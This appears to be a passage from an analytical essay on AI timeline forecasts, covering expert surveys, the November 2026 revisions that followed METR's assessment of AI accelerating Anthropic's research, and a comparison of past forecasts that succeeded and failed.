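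The wording of the question affected the answers more than the year's events did, as it had also affected them in 2016. Respondents who named a year put even odds 17 years away, while the answers of those who gave probabilities for fixed dates implied 34 years. Grace and colleagues averaged the two in both 2022 and 2023, so the 13-year shift between the surveys is real, but the date of 2047 deserves little trust.

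That date is still open, but some of the other forecasts have been settled. The researchers thought AI was 27 years from solving a long-standing problem such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, seven famous mathematics problems that each carry a $1 million prize. According to Todd, a further survey of more than a thousand researchers in December 2024 gave a median of about 2054, so a year of progress had not brought the date any closer. In September 2026 an OpenAI model solved one of the problems, on the equations of fluid flow. Patel (2026) notes in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* that it took 88 hours.

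Almost nobody predicted this. Todd had given it a 7% chance of happening by the end of 2027. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, did predict it in July 2025, and Gary Marcus called his forecast "pure fantasy".

80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* concludes from cases like these that researchers' estimates have historically been too pessimistic. It also reports that in 2023 researchers' median estimate was a 5% chance that AI could do an AI researcher's job by 2033.

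### The revisions of November 2026

Three years later, several well-known forecasters thought it more likely than not that AI would do that job within a year or two. The immediate cause was METR's assessment of Anthropic, published on 5 November 2026. According to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026), METR's team spent 11 weeks on the assessment and interviewed roughly 15 employees. METR found that progress at Anthropic had about doubled in speed, and guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration.

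The AI Futures Project, which wrote *AI 2027*, responded five days later. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, now think a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development. They define this as AI so good that a company would rather dismiss all its human researchers than do without it. They give a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will exist before 2028.

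The project's forecasts have moved both earlier and later. The table shows those of Daniel Kokotajlo, its best-known member, though they are not all for the same milestone. The 2025 figures come from AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*.

| Date of forecast | Milestone | Kokotajlo's median |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Intelligence explosion | 2028 |
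| August 2025 | AGI | End of 2029 |
| November 2025 | AGI | Around 2030 |
| April 2026 | AI that replaces human programmers | Mid-2028, previously late 2029 |
| August 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | End of 2028 |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | 2027 |

Kokotajlo has revised his forecasts in both directions, which is to his credit, since someone who follows the evidence should not be able to predict the direction of the next revision. But the reasons for a revision can mix measurement with impression. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026), in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, gave several reasons for the April change. One was that new measurements had led Kokotajlo to shorten his estimate of METR's doubling time from 5.5 months to four. Another was that he had cut the 80% time horizon he thought an AI would need to replace programmers from three years to one, because he found Claude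 Opus 4.6 impressive. At the new doubling time, that second change alone brings the forecast forward by about six months. By August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, conceded that it was unclear whether any finite time horizon would be enough.

For the November forecast the project used other quantities.

| What Lifland and colleagues extended | Date for a superhuman AI researcher |
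|---|---|
| AI's judgement about which research to pursue, in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| The speed-up that staff say they get from AI, as an exponential | Mid-2028 |
| The share of Anthropic's research tasks at each level of automation | Late 2027 |
| The speed-up in software research for each point on the Epoch index | July or December 2027 |
| The project's own model, keeping only runs that match METR's November estimate | February 2027 |

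The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because most of these methods draw on Anthropic's recent experience. If the company has had an unusual year, all the methods that rely on it will be wrong.

On 19 November, Croxton (2026) reported in *‘I was seriously wrong’* that experts thought superintelligent AI might arrive as soon as 2027. He noted that AI was speeding up research, which could create a runaway loop.

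Patel also changed his mind. Earlier in 2026 he would have said superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. On 13 November he wrote that AI was at most a couple of years from matching the best human AI researchers, and that AI at least as good as the best experts in every field would follow by 2030. He cited METR and evidence from AI companies. At OpenAI, the tenth of researchers who used AI most went from using about $1,000 of coding agents a day at the start of the summer to more than $7,000 by the end of August. Anthropic reported that Claude led more than 26% of its AI research work in August, up from under 1% in February.

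Patel's other reason is mathematics. He accepts Toby Ord's point that AI has shown very little ability to ask powerful questions or open new fields. He replies that AI research needs this ability less than mathematics does, because a laboratory mainly wants to know whether a new recipe trains a better model, which it can test by experiment. The argument is an analogy rather than a projection, and Epoch AI's test, in which two models failed to match a recent human training method, counts against it. Checking a proof also takes far fewer resources than a large training run.

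### New evidence, or the same extrapolation again?

METR tried to measure whether AI has sped up AI research, which earlier forecasts had to assume would happen one day. The answer bears directly on what is causing the trend. Lifland and colleagues take METR's report to imply that AI alone makes progress 1.7 times as fast. Even Kokotajlo's model, the most aggressive in the project, had given less than a 4% chance of an effect that large by November 2026.

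Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains why a doubling would matter so much. (She works at METR but did not work on the report.) Progress comes partly from extra computation and partly from better methods. If computation grows no faster than before, methods have to improve more than twice as fast to double the total, perhaps two to three times as fast. Finding better methods in turn takes both researchers' work and computation for experiments. In a simple model where the two matter equally,

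rate of improvement = √(work × experiments)

With the experiments held fixed, improving methods two to three times as fast takes four to nine times as much work. New ideas also get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, so Cotra roughly estimates that this speedup would take ten times as much work today. She calls the estimate very uncertain, but Anthropic's staff report informally that AI models help them get about 12 times as much done. If this help keeps growing as models improve, the naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year.

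Each later step in that chain multiplies any error in the first, which is uncertain. Lorica reports that the measured acceleration ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times, depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks. It falls to 1.4 times when models from other companies are included. If methods improved only 1.4 times as fast, Cotra's formula would require about twice as much work rather than four to nine times as much. Outsiders also cannot check the redacted evidence that METR found most informative.

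The dates still come from extrapolation. METR estimated how fast Anthropic was moving in October 2026, and the forecasters assumed that the pace would hold or increase and judged how much further AI has to go.

The revisions are also not separate pieces of evidence. Patel's argument from mathematics deserves some weight of its own, but much of the rest comes from one METR report that several people read in the same fortnight. Suppose that METR's findings move someone from a 20% chance of superhuman AI by 2029 to 50%, a fourfold change in the odds. If the same person instead treats the responses of the AI Futures Project, Cotra and Patel as three independent discoveries of that strength, the odds go from 1:4 to 16:1, a probability of 94%.

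Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, suspects that many people were catching up with evidence they had ignored. Anthropic and OpenAI had been describing their internal pace for months, and he asks what anyone had expected METR to find. He agrees with the direction of the revisions but puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at slightly under 50%, and warns that small differences in acceleration change the date dramatically.

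### What separates the hits from the misses

| Forecast | What it rested on | Target | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simon and Newell: chess champion by 1968 | Impression of early programs | One ability | 1997 |
| Simon: any human work by 1985 | Impression | All abilities | Not yet |
| Ratings line from 1983: chess champion by about 1993 | Measured trend in playing strength | One ability | 1997 |
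| Moravec: humanlike computers by 2010 | Measured trend in computing speed | All abilities | Not by 2010 |
| Brin: driverless cars for ordinary people by 2017 | Road tests | A service people can use | 2020, in one area |
| Hinton: better than radiologists by 2021, or perhaps 2026 | Measured trend for photographs | An ability, but also jobs | Partly right on ability, wrong on jobs |
| Steinhardt's forecasters: about 50% on MATH by 2025 | A few months of scores | One test | 2022 |
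| Superforecasters: Olympiad gold in 2035 | Judgement | One test | 2025 |

The best long-range forecast in the table extended a long record of the ability it predicted, and the trend had a known cause. Measurement alone did not make forecasts accurate. Moravec measured an input, Hinton measured a neighbouring task, and Steinhardt's forecasters had hardly any history to use. The logistic curve that Ge and colleagues fitted to METR's time horizons in early 2026 used measurements of the right quantity, but it failed within weeks because its shape was wrong. Forecasts based on impressions have erred in both directions. Simon's was decades too early, while the veterans Hanson surveyed implied a rate of progress in language that now looks far too slow.

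Forecasts about specific tasks are easier to score, but not always easier to get right. The researchers of 2016 expected AI to fold laundry sooner than it did and to win the Putnam competition decades later than it did. A broad forecast, such as one that machines will do "any work a man can do", comes true only when they can do the hardest job, so a single ability that is difficult to automate can delay the whole thing.

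Some forecasts of AI use have been too low, unlike those for driverless cars and radiology. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to be earning a combined $90 billion a year by the end of 2026, and Todd reports that they reached $100 billion in July. Even *AI 2027* predicted that the leading company would be earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning about $65 billion. A firm can start paying for a coding agent in an afternoon, whereas a driverless taxi needs a permit and a hospital needs someone to take responsibility for the diagnosis. Most forecasters correctly predicted, however, that AI would have no large effect on employment or economic output by now.

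By these standards, the forecasts of November 2026 resemble both the successes and the failures in some ways. They concern AI's abilities rather than its use, and they start from measurements. But the measurements cover about a year at one company, much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers, and the target includes everything a research staff does. The AI Futures Project's date can at least be checked by the end of 2027.
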